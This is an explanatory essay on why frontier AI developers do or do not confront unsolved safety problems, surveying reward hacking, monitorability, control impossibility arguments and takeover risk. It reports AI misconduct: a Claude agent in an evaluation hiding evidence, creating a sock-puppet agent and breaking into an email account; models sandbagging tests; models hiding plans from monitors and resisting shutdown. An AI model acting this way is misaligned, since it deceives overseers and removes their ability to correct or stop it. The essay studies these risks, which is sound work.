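# Incentives of frontier AI developers to deal with unsolved safety problems

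## What is unsolved in AI safety, and what developers can do about it

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces a safety index from the summer of 2025 that graded seven of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. None got better than a D for its preparations against extreme risks from future systems. Some of these companies say openly that important safety problems are still unsolved, and they continue to build more capable models. Whether a developer confronts or avoids such problems depends partly on technology, but also on money, rivalry and how willing people are to hear bad news.

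A developer first pre-trains a neural network, which learns patterns from an enormous quantity of text and other data. Much of the post-training that follows is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers do not write the resulting behaviour line by line. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers therefore cannot fully predict or control what a trained model will do. Most of the unsolved safety problems stem from this limited ability to predict and control models.

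### Alignment, control and monitorability

Take an AI assistant with access to someone's email, calendar and bank card, and an instruction to book a cheap flight to a wedding.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. For example, suppose a user asks an assistant to book a cheap flight to a wedding. The assistant is misaligned if it books a flight that arrives the day after the ceremony because that flight is the cheapest, since the user wanted a low fare that would still get them there in time.

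Control is people's ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system, whatever the system would choose. The traveller has control if she can stop the booking by blocking the card or switching the assistant off halfway through. This control is useful because it does not depend on the assistant behaving well.

Monitorability is how well people can tell from a model's reasoning and behaviour what it is doing and why. If the traveller finds the wrong ticket in her inbox, she can use a faithful record of the assistant's searches and reasoning to see whether it misread the date or ignored it. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, uses nearly the same definition but also includes any other available evidence.

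Reliable alignment would make the other two much less important, but nobody has achieved it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes it more important to oversee AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little human input. According to Bengio and colleagues, a serious loss of control would require a system capable of undermining human control, a propensity to do so, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Alignment work targets the propensity, while limits on a system's access and permissions target the opportunity. A company can impose those limits without knowing what the model would do if left alone.

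### Four unsolved problems

An unsolved safety problem is a known way for advanced AI to go wrong for which nobody has shown a reliable remedy. Developers may still have remedies that work some of the time.

Training that rewards high scores can teach a model to game the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a game-playing agent that put collecting reward ahead of other measures of success. The reward was only a stand-in for what the programmers wanted. With language models, the grader is often a person, and people make mistakes. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, models trained on human feedback became more persuasive to their graders, but their answers were correct no more often than before.

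Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that trains models on people's ratings of their answers, gave a more recent illustration at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his example, which came from a UK AISI safety evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. To get past a human maintainer, it hid evidence of what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user of the product and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. Christiano attributes this behavior to training that rewarded finishing tasks and little else. The incident is consistent with his diagnosis but does not establish it, since other faults in training could produce the same behavior, and a single case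 does not show how often such things happen.

Christiano told the Toronto audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the chance at roughly even if development continues as fast as possible. The following week he told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field) within a year if nobody slows down. These are personal judgements, and although Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he was speaking as a private citizen. Experts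 disagree widely. Bengio and colleagues report that some find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. Reward hacking is a real problem whichever of these estimates is right.

Good behaviour learned in training may also fail to carry over to new situations, even when the scoring is faultless. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This could happen because getting the coin and going to that spot had earned identical scores in training. The failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The obvious fix in the coin game is to vary the coin's position, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list every way in which the world will differ from training. Some of the most important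 differences, such as the model being more capable than the people checking it, may arise late. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for an internal Anthropic audience, evhub (2025) calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. These opinions are compatible if good behaviour today is weak evidence of how models will behave in conditions that none has yet met.

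A third difficulty is that developers may not always be able to rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. A monitor, often another model, can read this reasoning for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, calls this a unique opportunity for oversight, but an imperfect one because some misbehaviour still goes unnoticed. If training penalises a model whenever it writes down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to omit the plan and keep cheating. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, warns that technical and commercial pressures could end this opportunity. It also concedes that scoring a model's reasoning steps as well as its answers might improve safety but make the steps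 less informative. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties on which monitoring depends are already weakening.

Finally, models may notice that they are being tested and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after the experimenters told them that high scores would bring restrictions. Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). This makes the other problems harder to handle, because developers need tests to find reward hacking or a badly generalised goal. It also makes written reasoning more valuable. OpenAI's o3 model generated text speculating that a task might be an alignment test, and researchers could see this only because it appeared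 in the chain of thought.

### What engaging with a problem costs

A developer engages with a safety problem when it devotes researchers' time or computing power to it, gives up revenue, or accepts delay. It can respond to a problem in five ways. It can deny it, postpone it, study it, reduce it with partial measures (safeguards that lower a risk without removing it), or hold back a system until someone has solved it. Only the last three count as engagement. Some executives who deny or postpone a problem may sincerely think the danger is overblown, and others may expect better tools next year. The current plan for aligning superintelligence, as Patel summarizes it, postpones the hardest part in the hope that AI systems will work out the solution while they are speeding up AI research.

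The chain of thought is a good case for comparing costs, because researchers have worked out some of them. Suppose a developer finds that its newest model's written reasoning no longer reliably matches what the model does.

If the company denies that this matters, perhaps by saying it never relied on the text for safety, it loses no money this quarter. But if the model later does damage that a monitor would have caught, the company might lose a great deal of money through lawsuits and lost customers, and people outside the company would bear some of the damage too.

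Postponement is about as easy at first, since the company just puts the problem on the list for the next model. But going back can become harder with every product built around unreadable reasoning, and postponement assumes that the company will still be able to act later. Christiano's case for slowing down challenges this assumption. He said in Toronto that "our brakes are not good enough" and that developers should slow now, until they have the means to slow later.

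To study a safety problem, a developer must pay for salaries and computing time, but it need not delay a release. For example, a team might plant misbehaviour, count how often a monitor catches it with and without the written reasoning, and repeat the test after each change to training. A bad result is uncomfortable for the company because having it on file makes the problem much harder to deny.

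Partial measures require the company to start changing the product. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, finds that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be as capable as a larger model that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power overall. A developer can also give the monitor more computing power, or ask the model follow-up questions and pass the answers to the monitor. These expenses recur with use. In a hypothetical case where longer reasoning added 20% to the cost of each request, a company that spent $10 billion a year on answering requests would pay another $2 billion a year for a safeguard that customers cannot see and that still misses some cases.

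The most expensive option is for the company to hold back the model until its reasoning is reliable again or, in a stricter version, not to train the next one. The company forgoes the revenue, keeps paying for its staff and data centres, and may lose customers to a rival. Nobody knows how long this will last, because the problem has no known solution. For comparison, Christiano estimates that fixing the labs' security against theft, a more familiar kind of engineering, would take at least months and possibly six to 12 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms in the meantime, and admits that his view is not widely held. In Toronto he described slowing down as "not training GPT-7", as opposed to giving up on AI.

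Partial measures against a safety problem take far more resources than studying it, and they begin to compete with the product for computing power and time. Bengio and colleagues expect companies that deploy AI to feel pressure to cut safeguards that are expensive or slow to develop. A developer's published safety research is therefore weaker evidence of its priorities than what it does when a safeguard or a delay would mean giving something up. Putting more resources into safety also does not guarantee a matching gain. Christiano thinks that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

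There are four competing views about what developers will do and whether it could be enough. The first is that people can never fully control highly advanced AI, however hard a company tries. The second is that control is possible but companies in a race will not achieve it. Christiano's worry about the attitude "if I don't do this, someone else will" fits this view, because he expects it to produce a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut safety in turn for fear of losing to each other. The third, held by developers, is that careful companies do more good by building at the frontier than by leaving it to others. The fourth, held by a different group of critics, is that the developers' warnings are self-serving or misplaced. Much of this disagreement is about facts. It depends on whether customers and investors pay for work on unsolved problems, whether one company can slow down while its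 rivals do not, and whether employees with bad news can get anyone to act on it. It also depends on what developers have done when safety conflicted with speed, and on whether partial measures add up to safety.

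## The case that highly advanced AI can never be fully controlled

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and one of the earliest researchers in AI safety, thinks no company will solve the problem of controlling superintelligence because it has no solution. He says he reached this view after almost a decade of work on the subject. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that complete control is impossible and that anyone who says otherwise should have to prove it. If he is right, even developers who take the problem seriously will eventually fail.

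He asks how people could stay safely in control of a superior intelligence while also benefiting from it, and he wants 100% certainty. He picks the hardest case, a superintelligence capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. He does call simple programs fully controllable, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, whose source code anyone can check.

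### The premises

The argument has five steps:

1. To control a system completely, people must be able to predict what it will do, understand why it does it, and verify that it is safe.
2. For a superintelligence, each of these abilities has limits that better engineering cannot remove.
3. So people cannot completely control a superintelligence.
4. When one mistake could end humanity, incomplete control is not enough.
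5. Nobody has shown that the problem is solvable, and the burden of showing it lies on those who say it is.

Yampolskiy offers a proof by contradiction that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could do so could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as more intelligent than any person.

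Being unable to predict everything an AI will do does not prove that it cannot be controlled. A club player cannot foresee the moves of a strong chess program, but she can safely predict that it will win and that it will never move a bishop straight up the board. Safety mostly depends on predictions like the second, about what a system will never do. But for a very general system, nobody may be able to list everything it must never do, as Yampolskiy argued on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). Testers can check that a flight-scheduling tool never books a departure after the date of arrival, but they have no such list for a system that invents new physics.

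He argues that no explanation of a superintelligence's decision can be both fully accurate and simple enough for a person to follow. A human mind has a finite number of states, and some possible minds have vastly more, so a person could never represent such a mind completely. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner either, and a good summary is usually enough. But a summary is useful only if it includes the dangerous part, and a deceptive superintelligence could leave that part out.

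Who bears the burden of proof is more a matter of policy than of logic. Yampolskiy says that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they spend resources on it, and that nobody has done this for AI control. He also quotes people who disagree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early AI safety researcher, points out that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single success would refute it. Christiano thinks that early failures are weak evidence of impossibility, because clean algorithmic problems usually turn out to be either solvable within ten years or provably impossible. So neither side has a proof. Regulators normally ask the maker of a dangerous product, such as a drug, to show that it is safe, but they do not ask for proof that nothing can ever go wrong.

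### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

- **Explicit control:** the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- **Implicit control:** the car stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder.
- **Aligned control:** the car works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
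- **Delegated control:** the car does not wait for an order. It stops at a gym because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

The car relies more on its own judgement with each step down this list. Explicit control keeps the passenger in charge, but the car could kill her by taking her words literally. She may be safer under delegated control, where the car is in charge. Implicit and aligned control each give up some safety and some of her authority. Yampolskiy concludes that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both", and compares people under a benevolent superintelligence to babies, whose parents look after them without taking orders from them.

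He has a separate argument against explicit control, modelled on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). In it, an AI is given the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order said. He says the AI is uncontrolled either way.

The paradox is sound, but it shows only that no system, intelligent or not, can carry out every order, including contradictory ones. No one would worry about a car that answered "I can't follow that instruction" and waited for another.

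The trade-off between safety and authority is more serious, but a designer can combine kinds of control. The car could choose for itself where to stop and still have a brake pedal that always works. Yampolskiy answers that an advanced system may learn to stop people from reaching the pedal, because it cannot achieve its goals if it is switched off. Even so, he accepts that developers could trade some capability for some control, and that the resulting system might be very useful and "present only a limited degree of risk".

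### What computability theory rules out

The mathematical part of the case concerns verification and starts with the halting problem. Some computer programs finish and others run forever. If a program is still running after a year, waiting longer may not reveal whether it will ever stop. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt.

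To see why, suppose someone had such a procedure, called the checker. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, looping forever if the checker predicts that it will halt and halting if the checker predicts that it will loop forever. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no checker can always be right.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning any property that some programs have and others do not. "Never harms a human" is such a property, if harm can be defined precisely enough.

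*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies the halting problem to AI. Suppose a procedure called Harm could decide, for any program and input, whether running the program will harm people. Take any program T with an input I, and build a new program that runs T on I and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if T halts. Harm could therefore decide whether T halts, which Turing and Church showed to be impossible in general. So Harm cannot exist, and neither can a containment system that relies on it to block every harmful action and allow every harmless one.

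To extend their argument from programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. They know that engineers prove things about restricted kinds of software, such as train-scheduling systems, but they think a machine built to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not work within those restrictions.

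### Choosing a program that can be checked

Rice's theorem applies equally to harmless properties. No procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it adds two numbers correctly, but engineers still build calculators that work. They write a specific program rather than picking one at random, and they can design it so that they can prove things about it.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER) made this objection soon after the journal published the paper. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares the problem to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. It also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs, since its designers could build it not to. But CSER concedes that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice,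 and calls this a great potential source of risk.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but they also describe how to build systems with guaranteed alignment. They start from components that people have proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve the property. One design adds a filter to a model that always finishes its computation. A second program, the judge, inspects each output, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless default. The combined system can therefore never produce an output that the judge would reject.

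This guarantee is real, but somebody still has to write a judge that recognises harm, which is most of the original problem. The guarantee can also fail when an engineer runs the model in a loop as an agent, because the judge has approved each output separately and not the whole sequence. The agent might also never stop, so Melo and colleagues would force the system to stop after a limited number of steps, which makes its properties decidable in principle but reduces what it can do.

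Even if a question about a model's behavior is decidable in principle, answering it may be impractical. Someone could check a model with a fixed input length by trying every input, but a message of 125 characters, at eight bits each, has $2^{1000}$ possible values, a number with 302 digits. Faster methods exist, but Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that checking even a simple feedforward network over its full range of inputs is NP-hard. This means every known general method can take impossibly long in the worst case as networks grow.

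A proof about one particular system is still possible. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) describes such a proof as the only way to get assurance in the strict sense, and notes that people already use this method for some conventional software. A program is safe in this sense if it never does harm. Testing can show that a program is unsafe by finding one harmful step, but it cannot prove that the program is safe, however many harmless steps it finds. Some safe programs have no proof of safety, and a proof only counts if the program that checks it accepts only valid proofs.

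Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He agrees that the containment proof covers only arbitrary programs and that researchers who plan to design a safe AI are correct in theory. But he replies that in practice the first general AI will be close to arbitrary, because its builders are unlikely to be people who care about safety. He says that at a machine-learning conference with over 10,000 attendees, perhaps 100, or about 1%, go to the safety workshop. Even if each of them is ten times as productive as the other attendees, their share rises only to about 9%. By his estimate, that leaves a 91% chance of an AI that nobody designed for safety from the start.

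This estimate is outdated. A few companies now build the most capable models, and some of them employ many safety researchers, so conference attendance is weak evidence of who will build the first superintelligence. But his conclusion has better support than his numbers. Even when a developer cares a great deal about safety, training a neural network produces a program that nobody has written or read. CSER's point about particular programs applies much better to ordinary software than to a neural network. The objection would help a developer only if it built AI differently, or confined a trained network inside a much smaller program that people can check.

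Self-improvement adds another difficulty, because a proof about today's system may not cover the one that replaces it. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* gives the example of an AI that acts only when it can prove that the consequences will be good, and that has to design a more powerful successor. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove that everything it proves is true. So the first AI cannot approve its successor just because the successor will also act only on proofs. It might still prove something narrower, such as that the successor can never send data outside a certain network, and the theorem leaves open how far such guarantees could go.

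### "Not fully" and "not well enough"

Even if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can fully control a superintelligence, people might still be able to control it well enough. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people use smartphones even though nobody has proved that an app could not set off a nuclear war. They call this "practical safety" but say it is not obvious that the same confidence would be reasonable for a superintelligence.

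Haider agrees with Yampolskiy that full control is impossible but, unlike him, concludes that developers should stop pursuing perfect containment, accept a small error rate, and use their computing power and money to detect and correct unexpected behaviour.

Yampolskiy replies that small errors add up. He said on The Great Simplification that developers are trying to build a "perpetual safety machine", which would have to avoid every mistake no matter how capable it became or who attacked it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps several people's arguments about AI risk, reconstructs his premises from an earlier interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. On that account, permanent safety would require writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Extinction would leave no chance to recover, as there is after a cybersecurity mistake. A system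 that modifies itself could also store parts of its code elsewhere, where no safety guarantee would cover them.

The arithmetic behind this reply is simple. If each action has a probability $p$ of failing, and a system takes $n$ actions, the probability of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a model fails on average once per billion actions, the chance of at least one failure is about 63% over a billion actions and above 99.99% over ten billion. A million copies of a model, each taking a thousand actions a day, would reach a billion actions in one day. To keep the chance of any failure below 1% over a billion actions, a developer would need a failure rate of about one per 100 billion actions.

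The formula assumes that failures are independent and that $p$ stays the same. Neither is likely to be true of AI. Copies of one model share its flaws, so they would tend to fail together. In an extreme case, there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the model has a flaw that makes every action fail, and otherwise it never fails. The average failure rate is the same as before, but the chance of seeing any failure in a billion actions is one in a billion instead of 63%. However, if one action fails, they all do, including those of any copies meant to monitor the others.

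Changes in $p$ matter just as much. A constant 1% risk per year adds up to about 63% over a century. If developers could halve the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total would stay below 2% forever. But the risk could also rise, and Yampolskiy expects failures to become more frequent and more serious as AI becomes more capable. An AI that was trying to escape control would wait for the situation in which its safeguards were weakest, so its failures would not be random.

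The formula also does not account for severity. If only one failure in a million were irreversible, and the failures were otherwise independent, the chance of an irreversible one over the same billion actions would be about one in a million. Most mistakes by today's systems are recoverable, such as a wrong answer or a deleted file. Yampolskiy's conclusion requires failures that nobody can catch or undo to keep happening. That may be true of a superintelligence, but it is a prediction about how such systems will behave and does not follow from the arithmetic.

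The comparison with perpetual motion has a similar weakness. Perpetual motion machines would break a known law of physics, but no established law rules out a less intelligent agent keeping control of a more intelligent one. Yampolskiy says there is no evidence that it can, which is a good reason for caution but not a proof that it can't. When Info-Tech Research Group asked why he did not put the chance of disaster at 100%, he said that he could be wrong and that one of his proofs might contain a mistake.

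His 2022 paper is also less absolute than its conclusion suggests. He writes that for existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety", but he ends by calling for more safety research because people can make AI "safer in proportion to our efforts". If effort reduces the risk, then the amount of risk left matters, and a theorem about certainty cannot determine that amount. By September 2026 he was going further, telling The Great Simplification that a pause would not be enough and that the world needs a permanent ban on general superintelligence. He would still allow narrow systems that do one job, such as predicting how proteins fold.

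### How developers have responded

In the same interview, Yampolskiy described two common reactions from other experts. Some tell him he is obviously right, no software is completely safe, and everybody already knows this. Others say AI will help people make AI safe when the time comes. He considers neither a counterargument, and he added that "some people get paid really well to keep working on it". He said experts tend to answer that they could solve the problem with more grant money, more time and a smarter team.

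Money may well explain why some people avoid the argument, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is correct. The first reaction is also more reasonable than he allows, because someone who agrees that no software is perfectly safe and keeps building presumably thinks perfect safety is the wrong standard. This is the objection that "not fully" controlled does not mean "not well enough" controlled, though a developer who makes it should explain what would be well enough.

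The second reaction is close to the current plan that Patel described, in which AI systems work out how to align their successors. Yampolskiy objects that this is circular, because a system able to control a superintelligence would have to be at least as intelligent, and people would then need a way to control that system too. The plan could still work if checking a safety proposal is much easier than inventing one, because weaker, better-understood systems could then check the work of stronger ones. Nobody has shown that this holds for a superintelligence.

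Yampolskiy thinks developers have a reason to keep building beyond good pay or having missed his argument. As he describes their reasoning, a company that stopped alone would gain nothing, because others would replace it. He says this makes sense in theory, and he wants the United States and China to pressure all the leading labs to stop together.

No frontier developer appears to have published a direct reply to his argument. Developers say they believe safe AI can be built, but this does not address his premises. Academics wrote the detailed CSER rebuttal, which responds to Alfonseca and colleagues. A developer could easily grant that perfect control is impossible, since it has never promised perfection. It would then have to say how often it expects its safeguards to fail, how bad the failures could be, and what evidence it has for both estimates.

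## The case that control is possible but racing companies will not achieve it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, expect today's AI companies to fail, as Yampolskiy does. But they don't think the problem is impossible. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that humanity could probably solve it with "a hundred years and unlimited retries". (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

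Yudkowsky and Soares think the chance to try again after a failure matters more than extra time. Scientists often agree on a wrong theory until the evidence forces them to drop it, as astronomers did when they believed that the Sun went round the Earth. If the favoured theory of alignment is wrong, researchers might find out only when a superintelligence kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think that even three hundred years of theoretical work would very likely produce the wrong answer if nobody could test it. On this view, a careful company would probably fail too, and rushing makes failure even more likely.

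### The test that nobody can repeat

Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". The book builds on this by dividing the future into Before, when AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or resist correction, and After, when they could if they wanted to. Developers need methods that work After, but they can test them only Before.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, also from the supplement, illustrates the problem with a co-worker called Bob. People who are thinking of making Bob dictator of their country first make him mock dictator of his town to see whether he abuses his power. They learn little from his good behaviour there, because the townspeople are watching and can still refuse him the real job, which gives him a reason to behave well even if he is untrustworthy.

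Developers could try to fool a weaker AI into believing it has a chance to take over, then train it not to try. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for this is less capable than one that could actually take over, and that hearing about an escape route is different from building one. Developers could also try to work out what an AI would do with real power by reading its mind. But that would require a theory of how minds change as they become more capable, and nobody could test the theory on a superintelligence beforehand.

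Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) adds cases from spaceflight. NASA designed its Viking 1 lander to receive software updates by radio so that engineers could fix faults after it reached Mars. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, and NASA never regained contact. A mistake in aligning an AI could also be impossible to fix if it made the AI resist later corrections.

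NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up over 11 months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and could test parts in vacuum chambers, but no test on Earth reproduced those 11 months. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that tests and earlier missions helped, but he thinks AI researchers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probes, and face a much bigger gap between test conditions and real ones.

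These cases show that people can learn a lot from tests and still fail, but not how likely failure is. Viking 1, NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, worked for six years before the bad update.

### Whether early failures teach enough

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who was working on alignment at OpenAI, objects in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) that the book describes accidents in reactors and spacecraft but leaves out the reactors that worked and the crews that came home. In the discussion under his post, he also objects to a story in which Bob, who stands for an AI, becomes dictator. He argues that developers will build many generations of Bob, who will do the work of an intern, then a senior employee, then perhaps a mayor. Trouble could first appear when Bob becomes dictator only if every earlier Bob hid his intentions perfectly while still making mistakes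 at everything else, which Barak finds very unlikely. He expects failures to grow visibly, so that if things end badly, people will have "had many shots and missed them all".

Recent experience supports part of this. Reward hacking and deception have appeared in AI systems too weak to take over the world, and researchers are studying both behaviors. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* says the old assumption that a catastrophe would come without meaningful warning now looks weaker.

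The reply is that fixing visible failures may not fix the ones that matter. Suppose a model deceives its testers, and the developer trains it until it stops. The training may have removed the tendency to deceive, or it may have taught the model to deceive only when it is unlikely to be caught. The test scores could be the same either way. The difference would show once a model was capable enough to succeed, and by then the developer could not repeat the test. One commenter told Barak that developers could catch scheming at every earlier capability level and still lose by missing it once at the last.

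Warnings are also of little use to people who can't interpret them. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of OceanGate, which took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. When experts said the hull would fail, OceanGate pointed to the sensors that monitored it. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency. The submersible made a few more deep dives without trouble and then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

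Another commenter on Barak's side answered the claim that After will be different. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, the commenter pointed out, because most differences between the two places don't affect it. The change from Before to After is harmful only if some difference between them breaks the alignment methods. An obvious candidate is that the model would have a real chance to win, but that matters only if the model already has a goal its developers don't share.

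The two sides disagree about how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. A researcher who replied under *Irretrievability* accepted that there will be critical tries, but thought that work with weaker AIs could substantially change the odds and that Yudkowsky had not properly accounted for this. Another called the disagreement quantitative and said the essay's arguments could not settle it. That seems right. Neither analogies with Mars probes nor the fact that today's failures are visible is enough to determine how much will carry over.

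### What accident investigators can do

Yudkowsky and Soares say AI is still at the stage of alchemy, and they use aviation as their example of a mature field. In *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, they write that the US Federal Aviation Administration handles over 44,000 flights a day, with about one fatal accident per 20 million flight hours. After an accident, investigators write a report of nearly two hundred pages.

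One of these reports concerns a fan blade that broke off in an airliner's left engine in 2018. The investigators found that blade number 13 had a fatigue crack that began at its root. They tested the metal, found that it met the specification, and ruled out a material defect. They also found that the crack had started close to where engineers had predicted the greatest stress. Then they compared the blade with others that had cracked. It had failed after 32,636 cycles of use and one in a 2016 accident after 38,152, while 15 other blades had cracks after an average of about 33,000. Figures like these help airlines decide when to inspect the blades still in service.

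When a chatbot flatters its users too much, the developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe in *Will there be warning shots?*. But nobody can identify the part of the network that failed or say how many other models have the same flaw. In the GitHub incident, for example, the Claude agent's actions are known but their cause is not.

Aviation also differs from AI in who investigates failures, which Yudkowsky and Soares leave out. They credit the FAA, but the accident reports come from the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of both the FAA and the airlines. AI companies largely investigate their own failures.

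The comparison with aviation fails as a guide to what AI companies should do. Aviation learned from crashes, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that engineering usually matures through trial and error. If they are right about the decisive test for AI, a failure would leave nobody alive to investigate it. It is also a little unfair to compare a young field with one that has had a century to improve, although early aviators mostly endangered themselves, whereas AI developers may be endangering everyone.

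They also compare the risk from AI with risks accepted elsewhere. NASA requires that a crewed launch have at most a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew, who are volunteers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, which is 27 to 68 times as high. The ratio is only a rough guide, because engineers can estimate the risk of a launch from what they know about the rocket's parts, whereas Amodei's figure is a personal judgement about many kinds of catastrophe. But a developer that rejects the comparison because nobody can calculate the risk of AI concedes that it understands its product less well than NASA understands its rockets.

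### Hopes in place of plans

According to the supplement, a mature science of alignment would let experts say which parts of an AI's thinking to monitor, what each signal means, and how the AI will change as it becomes more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares think that companies instead hope that alignment will be easy, that measurement will reveal any problem in time, or that AI systems will do the difficult part. They compare these proposals to medieval recipes for turning lead into gold, where having half a dozen recipes did not mean that one was likely to work.

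A related argument compares AI companies with a civilisation that was solving alignment on purpose instead of hoping for luck. Such a civilisation would probably work like the Apollo programme, where engineers ran many simulations and planned for remote possibilities, or like cryptography, where experts spend years trying to break a new cipher before anyone relies on it. Because researchers disagree widely about how hard alignment is, it would either settle that question before building a superintelligence or prepare for the worst answer. According to this argument, AI companies do neither. They act as if the view that alignment is hard were certainly false, and they seldom explain in public why they think so or debate it with pessimists.

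A company that thought there was a 20% chance that alignment is very hard would have good reason to fund research that is useful only in that case, and to decide in advance which results would make it stop. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). But under that rule the company keeps building while the question is open, whereas NASA's rule is not to launch until a flight has been shown to be safe.

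A company's actions are weak evidence of what its people believe. An Anthropic document calls alignment a hard, unsolved problem, so at least one person there clearly doesn't rule out the hard version. A company might also take that version seriously and build anyway because it expects that a less careful rival otherwise would. That could explain why it keeps building, but not why it would skip precautions that take little time.

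### Volkswagen and Boeing

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* that the most reckless companies can still be run well enough to build a superintelligence, because "corner-cutting is often competitive". Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers knew about flaws in the 737 MAX's flight-control system and played them down, and two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Both companies were under pressure to sell high-performance products sooner and more cheaply than their rivals, and both are still very large companies.

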